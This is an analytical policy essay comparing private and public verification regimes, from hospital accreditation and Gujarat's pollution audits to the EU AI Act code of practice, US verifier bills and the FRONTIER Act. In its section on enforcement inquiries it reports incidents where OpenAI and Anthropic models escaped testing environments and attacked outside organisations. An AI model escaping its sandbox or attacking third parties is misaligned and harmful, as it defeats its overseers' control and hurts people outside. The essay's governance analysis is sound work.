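American hospitals that want payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, can either have a state agency inspect them or pay a private accreditor that the federal government has approved. This choice is much like that of a Belgian electricity company. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed, using 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over.

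| Outcome, adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals | Private accreditation | State review |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

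Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the study's standard for statistical significance, and one favored accredited hospitals while the other favored unaccredited ones. If private accreditors were as lenient as Gujarat's auditors and this harmed patients, accredited hospitals should have done noticeably worse, but they did not. They also did not do clearly better, even though richer hospitals might be expected to choose accreditation.

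The hospital study is a much weaker test than the one in Gujarat. Hospitals chose their type of inspection, and 93% of those under state review had fewer than 100 beds, so the statistical adjustments had to correct for large differences between the groups. Every hospital was inspected in some way, so the study can't show what would happen without inspection. Most importantly, it measured patients' health, not whether the accreditors reported honestly. Malpractice suits and pressure from insurers could keep hospitals safe even if their accreditors were careless.

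Defenders of accreditation object that the study measured the wrong outcomes. Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, argues that researchers should measure what accreditation is designed to improve. He counts 135 of 170 statistical studies in favour of accreditation or certification. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 15 studies that reported better clinical outcomes and five that reported no effect. By contrast, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety.

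Accreditation may well help hospitals that take it seriously, but Lam and colleagues provide more relevant evidence on whether a private accreditor does the job as well as the state. They also cite a study of surprise visits by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor. Patients admitted during the week of a visit were less likely to die, but mortality then returned to its usual level. Some hospitals apparently take more care while inspectors are watching, and an accreditation lasting up to three years would not reveal this.

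### What India did with the results

Nobody seems to have repeated the full Gujarat experiment elsewhere, but the state's regulator adopted parts of it in 2015. The new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and checks on their accuracy, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement from J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. The regulator also acted on advice to pay auditors a fee set in advance, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* from 3ie, which helped fund the study.

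No published follow-up seems to have checked whether the reports stayed accurate. The researchers warned that the effect could fade after two years, for example if auditors began to collude with the people who check them. They also thought changing auditors every year would suit some industries badly. An accountant needs time to learn a client's books, so longer assignments might work better in accounting. This also matters for proposals on who should choose AI auditors.

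In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national rules for environmental audits. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that these rules also assign auditors at random. Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025* notes that they leave fees, payment and the method of random assignment to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. If the guidelines let plants pay their assigned auditors directly, or provide for few repeat measurements, the Gujarat results may not predict how honest the audits will be.

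## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

Unlike Gujarat's factories, which had to submit a private audit every year, developers of frontier models do not need one to sell their models in the EU. The AI Act sets duties for developers and gives them three ways to show the European Commission that they comply. Most large developers have chosen a voluntary code of practice, which has less legal force than a harmonised standard but may influence what officials look at.

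### Four duties and three ways to show compliance

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, explain that the Act initially identifies these models by a threshold of 10^25 computing operations used in training, a tenth of the figure in several US laws and bills. They estimate that about 33 models were above the threshold in July 2025, although the code's drafters expected to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time.

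The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the provision that sets out the duties. A provider of such a model must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
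- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55(2) then gives the provider a choice of how to demonstrate compliance.

| Route | What the provider does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | Follows a European standard listed in the Official Journal | The Commission has to disprove compliance with the duties that the standard covers |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Follows a code that the authorities have found adequate | The provider may rely on the code as evidence, but gets no presumption |
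| Other adequate means | Designs its own measures | The provider has to show that they are adequate, and the Commission assesses them |

Article 53(4) gives providers of all general-purpose models similar options for their more basic duties, such as documenting the model. No harmonised standard for these models exists yet, so providers have to choose between the code and their own methods.

### What the code asks for

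Standards bodies often take years to agree on a text, and the duties were due to apply from August 2025, so the EU needed something faster. The AI Office organised the drafting of a code, led by thirteen independent experts. More than 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part through workshops and written comments. Companies could therefore lobby the drafters, but they did not write the text themselves, whereas industry experts often do so on standards committees. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, after eleven months.

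The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety chapter deals with systemic risk. Suppose a company is developing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Under that chapter, it would have to:

- write a safety framework, which defines in advance how it will assess the risk and how much risk is too much;
- test the model at set points during development, for example by having specialists try to get dangerous instructions out of it;
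- compare the results with its thresholds and decide whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop;
- protect the model's parameters from theft;
- send the AI Office a report on the model at or shortly after its release, and have a process for reporting incidents.

The chapter requires "state of the art" safeguards without describing them. That is sensible in a field that changes so quickly, but it lets the company decide much of what counts as state of the art, and the company also writes the framework that officials will hold it to.

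The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is roughly as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. It also doesn't need them if it started looking early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company may also fail to find anyone suitable because it offers them little time or poor access. Companies that do use an outside evaluator choose it themselves, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

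Soder and Prović also point out that earlier drafts included whistleblower protections. The final text refers only to the existing EU directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States, where several of the largest developers are based. An engineer there who knew that a company had ignored its own test results would have less protection than the drafters intended.

### Who signed, and what they get for it

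Joining the code resembles joining Safe Harbor. A senior executive signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. The company needs no prior audit and can withdraw at any time.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Tech Policy Press reported in July 2026 that Meta had not signed at all. Many of the smaller signatories probably don't make models with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter matters little to them.

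For companies that follow the code, the European Commission promises to "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code". Companies that don't follow it have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

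Signing the code can also reduce a fine. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis written while the code was still a draft, Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Certificates play a similar role in GDPR fines, and in both cases the size of the reduction is unclear.

The same analysis seems wrong to describe adherence to an adequate code as a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", and the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge advises companies that the code does not provide one. If the AI Office suspects that a signatory protects its models poorly against theft, it does not have to presume that the company complies. It can treat adherence as one piece of evidence, as data protection authorities do with a GDPR certificate.

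In practice the difference may be smaller. An official who monitors adherence will mostly ask whether a company did what its safety framework describes. A busy office could easily neglect the harder question of whether the framework was good enough to begin with. Soder and Prović name the AI Office's capacity and technical expertise as the first challenge for the arrangement. If the office is short of experts, the reports that signatories submit, including any findings from evaluators they have chosen, could become de facto regulatory evidence.

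Signing may also attract scrutiny. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warns that some companies may stay out because they expect the Commission to pursue signatories that break their promises. Safe Harbor members ran a similar risk with the FTC. The Commission's threat of extra requests for companies that stay out is meant to discourage this, and its treatment of Meta will help show whether the threat works.

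The Commission could also give the code more force by approving it and granting it "general validity" in the EU under Article 56. The Act does not define that term, but one reading is that the code would then bind every provider, including those that refused to sign. So far the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed only that the code is an adequate voluntary tool.

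### The delayed standards

Most work on AI standards concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU usually relies on standards bodies for the technical details, but that process has been slow here. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver standards by April 2025. A new request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the rules for high-risk systems were supposed to start.

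Lawmakers postponed the rules because companies would have had almost no time to adapt. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the higher-than-expected compliance burden to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Although standards are formally voluntary, their absence helped delay the law by 16 months or more.

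The first standard is now ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces a standard for quality management systems, which sets out how a provider of AI systems should organise and document its work. The Commission listed the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law. A provider of high-risk systems that follows the standard can therefore claim a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, more than a year before most of the duties begin.

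No harmonised standard for general-purpose models seems to be under way. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but all of them concern AI systems or their providers. It says the current work focuses on high-risk systems. Because providers may rely on the code until a standard for their models is published, the code could remain the usual way to show compliance for years.

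A standard for frontier models would appeal to companies because it would shift the burden of proof to the Commission. But the first listed standard came almost three and a half years after the first request, and it covers management procedures, which change slowly. Methods for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack could be out of date by the time a committee agreed on them. The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, which is not very fast either, but it can propose updates in between.

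Soder and Prović note that the bodies that write such standards usually allow only limited public input, and that participation fees can exclude smaller organisations. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the work on AI standards is. The Commission has some control beyond its usual final review, because its officials attend the meetings as observers. For general-purpose models, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office would also have to find the standard suitable before companies got the presumption of conformity.

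### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

While the European standards were delayed, many companies got certified under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is roughly the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

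CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. It says large technology companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations.

If the company with the biological-weapons problem held this certificate, its auditor should have checked that someone was responsible for the risk and that the company had a procedure for assessing it. The auditor would not normally have tried to get dangerous instructions out of the model. CEPA similarly notes, about everyday risks, that the certificate does not guarantee that people cannot misuse Anthropic's Claude. Article 55, by contrast, requires tests of the model itself.

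An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act because Article 40 covers only European harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal. European standards bodies often adopt international standards as their own, so the Commission could have asked them to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. It decided that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and requested EN 18286 instead. EN 18286 would not help a developer show compliance with Article 55 either, because it supports the rules for high-risk systems, not those for general-purpose models.

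A company that has not signed the code could still submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its "other adequate means". The certificate would be reasonable evidence that the company has a working process for handling incidents, but very weak evidence about what its model can do. CEPA thinks companies will probably want both the ISO certificate, which customers around the world recognise, and the European standard. Large companies can afford both, but small ones may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

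### What the Commission can check for itself

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, a company can also be fined just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. These powers could matter a good deal, because before they began the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed to give it access only in June 2026.

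The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the internal parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, so that the company can't learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them.

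The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but it chooses them itself, from a call for applications, a standing list or its panel of scientific advisers. When it judges their independence, it has to consider:

- any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- any contracts with the company under evaluation or another provider over at least the previous 12 months;
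- any earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission.

A company can object to an expert but cannot choose a more lenient replacement. This removes the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed by assigning auditors at random. However, many of the people who know how to test frontier models have probably worked for the companies that make them. The regulation does not automatically exclude such people, but if the Commission applied the independence test strictly, it could have trouble finding anyone with enough experience.

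In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a prima facie finding of infringement and there is a risk of serious damage. The overseers of banks' technology suppliers under DORA have much weaker powers, since their recommendations are not binding.

The Commission also has sources of information that do not depend on the companies' reports. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a panel of 60 independent experts, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on somebody else's model. The public will see less of this evidence, because the Commission may not disclose business secrets from its proceedings and its outside experts must keep what they learn confidential. But Commission officials can keep the documents and base a fine on them, unlike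 the American nuclear inspectors who could only read INPO's reviews.

It is uncertain whether the Commission will use these powers often. Civil-society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to Tech Policy Press. But the Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules, and President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July 2026. The Commission has some reason to rely on the code, because monitoring a code that the companies have already accepted is cheaper than evaluating their models and less likely to start a trade dispute.

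### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic also reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies. According to the European Commission, the panel of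 scientific advisers held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

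Both companies signed the whole code and still faced questions, which is some evidence that the Commission won't presume that companies adhering to the code comply with the Act. It is weak evidence about routine supervision, because the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves and the press had covered them widely. A failure known only inside a company would be a much harder test of how well adherence is monitored.

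The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, and some lawyers think it does not.

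However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to apply the duty to the development of models that a company sells or later puts on sale. Whether the duty covered the incidents would then depend largely on which models were involved and whether they ever reached the market.

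The code may go further than the Act here, because signatories agree to assess risks at set points throughout development. But Article 101 lets the Commission fine companies for breaking the Act, and a company that breaks a commitment in the voluntary code has not necessarily broken the Act. If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, a signatory could ignore its commitments on testing before release without risking a fine. Officials would then depend largely on what companies and their chosen evaluators decide to tell them about what happens before release.

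## Licensed private verifiers in US state law and the FRONTIER Act

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice choose their own outside evaluators, who need no official approval. Several American proposals would instead rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed or approved by government. The proposals differ considerably in what a developer gains from a favourable assessment.

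### Regulatory markets and private governance

The idea comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". The government sets a target level of safety and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must pay one of them for oversight, but can choose which one and switch.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises the idea but summarises the case for it. Legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Private regulators are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods.

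Licensing private regulators works best where the government can measure results. If AI models helped thousands of fraudsters a year, officials could count the cases and drop the regulators whose clients did worst. But the clients of a strict regulator and a careless one will probably both go years without causing a catastrophe. In the meantime, the regulators would compete mainly on price and convenience.

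*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) turns Hadfield's idea into a voluntary scheme. A public commission would license private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety standards, audit participating developers once a year, and certify those that pass. In return, certified developers would get a safe harbour against tort claims (lawsuits for wrongful harm) over other people's misuse of their models.

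If a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family could sue the criminal. They could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, not merely careless. But if the model had escaped from the developer's testing environment and attacked the hospital, the family could sue the developer as usual, because the safe harbour covers only misuse by others. The safe harbour would not have protected OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident for the same reason.

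Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern the development of frontier models, because judges and juries with no technical knowledge would write the first real safety standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. Claimants would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. He also notes that people can't sue the phone company when someone defrauds them by phone. That comparison seems weak for catastrophic risk, because a phone line gives a criminal no expertise, while a model might supply the knowledge a would-be attacker lacks.

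Ball anticipates that developers might choose the most lenient private body. If the commission found that a body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and all of the body's clients would lose their protection at once. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a careless certifier. But revocation might be too drastic to use. If one body had certified the three largest developers, the commission would have to expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's accident. Ball calls the penalty "a blunt instrument" for serious misconduct, which suggests that moderate leniency would mostly go unpunished.

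One of Ball's variants offers weaker protection, with a safe harbour that covers only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, the developer gets either a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care or no protection. The choice between full and limited protection matters more for catastrophic risk than any other detail of the scheme, because the full version would protect a developer even after the worst disasters.

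### Three state measures

Ball wrote the proposal while he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned it into model legislation. He was also affiliated with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, but wrote only for himself. AI Frontiers reports that Fathom backed California's SB 813, which failed. Connecticut enacted a more cautious version in spring 2026 as part of SB 5, a wider AI law. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires outside audits.

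| Measure | Who does the checking | What a favourable finding does for the company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (failed) | A private organisation accredited by the state attorney general | Shields it from tort liability |
| Connecticut SB 5 (enacted) | Up to five IVOs approved by the consumer protection department, in a pilot lasting several years | Helps it in court, without a complete shield |
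| Illinois SB 315 (passed) | A third-party auditor, every year from 2028 | Audits are compulsory, so the company needs one to obey the law, not to earn protection |

In the hospital case, SB 813 would probably have ended the family's claim against a certified developer. In Connecticut, the developer could cite its certificate, but the family could still win. In Illinois, the audit report might help either side, depending on what the auditor found.

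A stronger legal shield makes a certificate more valuable and gives developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier. Partnoy saw the same problem in credit ratings, which companies bought for their legal effect. But a voluntary scheme needs some reward, or few companies will join. Connecticut's compromise is sensible for a pilot, because mistakes by one of the five IVOs would do limited damage. The pilot could also produce the first evidence on how licensed verifiers behave, if the state learns about failed applications as well as certificates.

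Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

### The two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal started as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released in June 2026. The draft also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, reports that the draft adopted the Illinois requirement for outside audits and greatly expanded it.

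The sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the usual 10^26 threshold for frontier models. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

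The bill would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and require two different private checks.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
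| Question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework, management and safeguards good enough? |
| Who checks | A competent third party, which needs no licence | An IVO licensed by the Under Secretary |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The company, which passes on a redacted copy | The company and the Under Secretary at the same time |

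Very large developers need both an auditor and an IVO. Suppose a company's framework commits it to having two biologists spend a week trying to get dangerous instructions out of each new model. The auditor checks that the biologists did this, while the IVO must judge whether two biologists and one week are enough. With audits alone, a company could get perfect results every year by following a weak framework. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how weak they could be.

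The IVO has a much harder question to answer, and the bill sets a loose standard for answering it. The IVO must judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large both are.

A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass a simple comparison of expected benefits and losses. Many people would still consider a 1% chance of such a disaster far too high. The bill sets no maximum risk, and it does not explain how to compare lives with profits or whose benefits count. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The Under Secretary could narrow the range of possible conclusions by setting minimum requirements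 for assessments, but without them a private firm would be making a political decision.

### Who would see the reports

The IVO sends its report directly to the government. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The developer must send the Under Secretary this opinion and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report.

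Sending the report to both at once makes it harder for a company to suppress unfavorable findings. But the company can still pressure the IVO privately before the report is sent, because the bill does not stop an IVO from showing its client a draft. Bond issuers used similar previews to shop for ratings.

Developers also have to publish a summary of each regular assessment and a redacted copy. They may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or their own safeguards, but they have to describe and justify what they removed. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a developer has removed too much, the Under Secretary reviews the redaction. Journalists and researchers have no right to request this review.

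They could not get the full report from the government either, because the bill exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption is broader than it needs to be, because it covers criticism of a company for rushing its tests as well as explanations of how to bypass a safeguard. Still, the public would learn much more than it does from INPO's confidential reviews of nuclear plants, and officials could keep the evidence.

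A more serious gap is that the duty to publish covers only an IVO's regular reports. If an IVO learns something between regular assessments that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it has to send a supplemental report only to the Under Secretary and the developer, within seven days. The public could therefore go on reading the favourable assessment for months after the IVO had withdrawn its conclusion.

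The bill is somewhat inconsistent about how much of the yearly compliance audit the government sees. The section on audits gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General a redacted report, but a general clause on redactions requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication. Together, they seem to give the Under Secretary the full audit and the Attorney General, who would have to enforce the law in court, only the redacted one. Developers may also forbid auditors to take notes or copy documents, which would make it harder for anyone to check an auditor's work later. Any such restrictions on IVOs have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO has to describe any significant ones in its report.

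### What would keep an IVO honest?

An IVO would need to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if, among other things, the IVO lost its independence, significantly departed from its plan, or used obsolete methods.

An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is probably the best incentive in the bill, because an IVO that suspects a problem protects its own business by reporting it. But the incentive only works if somebody discovers that the model is unsafe, and most of the evidence would come from the IVO itself.

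The House of Representatives' bill provides a check on IVOs by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, to see whether the company has fixed a problem, or to follow up after an incident. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, so a busy or reluctant Under Secretary might never order one. It also does not require random selection or bar the original IVO from checking its own work.

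A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. An American court therefore could not hold an IVO liable for carelessness, unlike the French courts that held TÜV Rheinland liable over PIP. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. Claimants would also need "clear and convincing" evidence, and could not demand documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss.

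Some immunity is defensible, because one catastrophe could produce claims far larger than a small testing firm's assets, and the most competent evaluators might refuse the work. Limiting damages to a multiple of the IVO's fees, for example, would address this concern while still penalising carelessness. The immunity also makes the other penalties more important, and these are weaker than they look. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. An IVO would mainly face the loss of its licence and any penalties under general laws against lying to the government.

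The key design flaw, according to AI Frontiers, is that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. The bill addresses this only in part. It bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's fee to the results, and bars financial interests between the two. The section on IVOs does not ban such fees and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Neither section prevents a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, so verifiers could compete on leniency, as New York's garages did.

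Under the bill, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent, and the Under Secretary could write strict rules. The reports would be useful, but they would come after any problem had occurred. It would be safer to require random assignment of IVOs to developers, or at least official approval before a developer changed its IVO.

### Would a good report help the developer?

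Unlike SB 813, the July bill gives a developer no safe harbour, presumption or discount on fines for a favourable report. A victim could still sue, and the government could still take a company to court for breaking the law.

A bad report from an IVO also has limited direct consequences. A developer must hire an IVO, give it access and respond to its recommendations, and can be fined up to $1 million a day if it doesn't. But the bill does not directly require the developer to follow the recommendations, although later regulations could. The yearly audit is riskier for a developer. The bill requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an auditor's finding of a breach is evidence of a violation that carries fines.

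The strongest government power is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process runs as follows:

- An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can also act without a referral.
- A provisional order can take effect immediately, without a hearing if there is no time for one, and lasts up to 45 days.
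- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has to decide within 30 days of the request.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on the basis of new findings.
- A company that disobeys risks a fine of $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to ten years in prison.

The bill would also make this the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

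A favourable report could become de facto regulatory evidence, with weight that the bill does not formally give it. At a hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A developer with a recent positive assessment would certainly present it, and the Secretary would need a good reason to disagree with the one organisation that had examined the company in depth. In a civil lawsuit, the developer could also use the report to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

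This matters less if the government has other sources of information. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and every three months large developers would normally send a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials could also demand the materials behind an IVO's report. But the bill gives them no express right to enter a developer's offices or test a model themselves, both of which the European Commission can now do. They could ask for another private assessment, but would have trouble using their own knowledge to dispute an assessment.

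### Insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers proposes replacing this arrangement with mandatory liability insurance that pays people harmed by a developer's models. The developer would still choose and pay its assessor, but the assessor would be an insurer, which would lose its own money if it overlooked a danger. The insurer would therefore have a reason to inspect carefully, charge risky developers more and insist on better safeguards.

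The incentive is better than an IVO's, but it weakens for the disasters that matter most because every insurance policy limits its payout. Suppose a policy pays at most $2 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance of an ordinary accident costing $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to society | $10 million | $1 billion |
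| Expected payment by the insurer | $10 million | $2 million |

The catastrophe's expected harm is a hundred times greater, yet the insurer has five times more reason to prevent the ordinary accident. A higher coverage limit would help, but no insurer could pay $1 trillion. The government could cover losses above the limit and charge developers for that coverage, though officials would then have to estimate the risk themselves.

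Insurers also usually base prices on past losses, but frontier AI has no record of catastrophes. Ball writes that when American liability law became unpredictable in the 1980s, makers of vaccines and aircraft, day-care providers and even local governments found insurance unaffordable, and some could not get it at all. If the law required insurance and no insurer would sell it, frontier development would have to stop. Some critics of the industry might welcome that, but a lack of insurance would be a strange basis for such a decision.

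Liability insurance also pays only when the insured company is liable. It would do little in a state that had adopted a measure like SB 813, because a shield against lawsuits would protect the insurer too. Insurance is probably most promising for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud, where insurers could learn from experience. For catastrophes, it could supplement public inspection but not replace it.

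### Pre-emption, secrecy and whistleblowers

The July bill's sponsors argue in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that its single national set of rules would avoid a patchwork of state laws and burden only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. They have a fair point about cost, since a developer would otherwise need to satisfy several states that ask for slightly different reports.

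The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, reports that the sponsors' summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois that the bill would override. Connecticut's pilot might survive if it offers companies a benefit without imposing any duty on them.

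The pre-emption clause covers every company that builds an AI model, but the federal audits cover only large developers. A developer that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would need no federal audit, and a state could not require one aimed at catastrophic risk. As training gets cheaper, more companies could build dangerous models on such budgets. The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets the official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

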